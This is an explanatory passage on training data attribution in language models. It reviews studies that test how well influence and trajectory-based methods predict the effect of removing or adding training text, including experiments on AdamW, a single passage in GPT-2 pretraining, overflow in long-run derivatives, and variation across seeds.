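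Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, dropped one example from one training step, left the rest of the run unchanged, and measured the difference at the end. For plain gradient descent, the predicted change in a question's loss is

$$\Delta L_q \approx \eta\; g_q \Big[\prod_{t}(I-\eta H_t)\Big]\, g_m^\top ,$$

where the product runs over all later steps. (With a fixed $H$, each factor is the 0.8 of the earlier example.)

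But language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep running averages of gradients and squared gradients. Dropping an example also changes these averages, which affect later steps, and the average of squared gradients appears in the denominator of each update. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that includes these effects. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance.

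| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

An explanation that assumes the wrong optimiser misses much of a training step's effect. Even the right formula predicts poorly for Llama at the higher learning rate. In experiments on small image classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that the remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. The GPT-2 tests started from a pretrained model, and the Llama tests were fine-tuning runs.

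A first gradient can also predict how long it takes to overwrite a fact. Because Adam's first step depends only on the gradient's signs, it lowers the loss by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert_1$, the learning rate times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, use this to estimate the number of steps as

$$\hat N = \frac{D}{\eta A\,\lVert g\rVert_1},$$

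where $D$ is the initial gap in log probability between the old and new answers and $A$ is one constant fitted to all their models. They tested it on models with 110 to 682 million parameters, trained on artificial biographies in either chronological or shuffled order.

Zhao and Zhu report close agreement, although the averages for one pair of models suggest some limits. The smallest chronological model started with a gap 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's and a gradient 2.82 times as large. By the formula, it should have needed 45% as many steps, but it needed 58% as many (51 against 88). The first gradient correctly predicted which model would need fewer steps but overstated the difference.

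### One passage in one batch

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) directly measured what a single text contributes to pretraining, which neither of the previous experiments shows. Speck and Shepard trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch. For 24 of the models, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a row containing a 194-token passage. Eight models received a passage about Jimmie Nicol, whose name appears four times in the training text, eight received one about an invented Gizmo Harrington, and eight received random characters. The other eight, called "twins", received no replacement. Models with the same seed had identical weights until step 200 and were trained on the same text afterwards.

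Speck and Shepard matched the two readable passages so that the changes the passages made to the batch's gradient differed in size by only 0.14%. This removes one obvious reason why one passage might have more effect than the other, though the two changes did not point in exactly the same direction.

Fifty steps later, the models that had read a passage predicted it better than the models that had read the other one, for all eight seeds. The difference was 0.039 nats per token for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol, or about 4% more probability for a typical token. At the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference for either passage, which fits the forgetting seen in OLMo.

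The null result for Harrington is more informative than the one for Nicol. At the end, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.025 nats for Harrington, so it would have found the original effect if it had persisted. For Nicol the threshold was 0.079 nats, which is larger than the original effect, so the experiment might have missed it even if it had not faded.

As the models forgot the passage, their weights moved further from those of their twins. For the Harrington models, the distance grew from 1.4 at step 249 to 237 at the end. Averaged over all three versions, the final distance was 44% of the distance between twins with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far as readable text. The movement made little difference to behaviour. The researchers mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above a straight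 line between the two models' losses. Between a changed model and its twin, this rise was 3% of the rise between models with different seeds. How far a text moves the weights is therefore a poor measure of what the model learned from it.

At the end of training, some changed models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never been trained on, in the same direction for all eight seeds. If Speck and Shepard had compared the models only with their twins, they could have mistaken this general drift for an effect of the passage.

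Their planned test compared how much the loss rose for the Nicol and Harrington models and found no detectable difference. They later added the tests of the passages themselves. The study covers one model size, one corpus, one pair of readable passages and one early step at the peak learning rate, so it doesn't show that a passage would fade as much if it came late in training or appeared more than once.

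### Leaving text out

The growing distance between twins also makes predictions over a long run difficult. Where the curvature is negative, the factor $1-\eta H$ is greater than one, so a small change grows. With $\eta=0.1$ and $H=-1$, the change becomes 2.6 times as large in ten steps.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the approximations of influence functions by differentiating the final loss through every training step. They keep the seed and data order fixed, so they predict how one particular model would have turned out. When they removed random 1% subsets of the instruction data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

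Pretraining is much longer. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to small models that learned arithmetic from scratch on a mixture of web text and artificial exercises. In an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as they carried it back through 30,518 steps. Growth of 0.4% per step would multiply it by about $10^{53}$, far beyond the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and nearly half of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth made the scores finite but not accurate, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds.

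The predictions were good over short stretches of training. Researchers removed 1% of the text from stretches of 100 steps and retrained a model with 152 million parameters from the same checkpoint. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.86 to 0.99 in four stretches before, during and after the model learned the skill. For the same removals, gradient products from a single checkpoint had correlations near zero. So even an exact derivative can explain a short stretch of learning well without explaining how the whole run produced the finished model.

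Sindlinger and colleagues tested the more specific claim that influential texts contain the fact or grammatical pattern a model is tested on. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing that fact or pattern. They kept only test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, which is evidence that the first model learned the fact or pattern from those sentences. On average, the texts that influence methods ranked highest were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

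The filtering can fail because models may learn a pattern from related text. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier work in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and models still learned to accept them. If models learned such phrases only from direct examples, removing those examples should have prevented this.

Planted errors make a cleaner test because the false answer has few other sources. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupts training examples, for instance by changing "Italy" to "Canada", and removes the ten examples ranked highest for each entity. After retraining, models gave the false answers less often when attribution methods, rather than baselines, had chosen which examples to remove.

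### A different seed

Lee and colleagues compared their rankings of individual blocks of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Each ranking was good at predicting the effects of removing blocks in its own run, but the correlations between rankings from different runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. So a statement such as "this paragraph taught the model to multiply" could be accurate for one model and useless for another trained on the same text.

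Larger groups of text gave more stable results. The exercises came in four formats, and in every run worked examples and isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues then continued training from a checkpoint, leaving out one format at a time, with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of text was removed at random. Without isolated facts, it solved 126. But the worked examples have the same layout as the test, so removing them may have weakened the model's grasp of the answer format as well as its arithmetic. Ranking the four formats by loss after removal gave the same order as ranking them by attribution score, but a match like this would happen by chance one time in 24.

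To explain what the data contribute regardless of the seed, researchers have to predict an average over many runs. Suppose removing a text raises the loss by 0.02 on average, while the seed alone makes the loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.01 takes 200 runs with the text and 200 without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes this approach and reports correlations approaching 90% for single removed examples when the averages include hundreds of seeds. That result is for a small MLP trained on data about concrete, not a language model. For GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that measures the effect of removing each of 50 examples over 50 seeds, which takes 2,550 training runs on at most 1,024 short sequences each.
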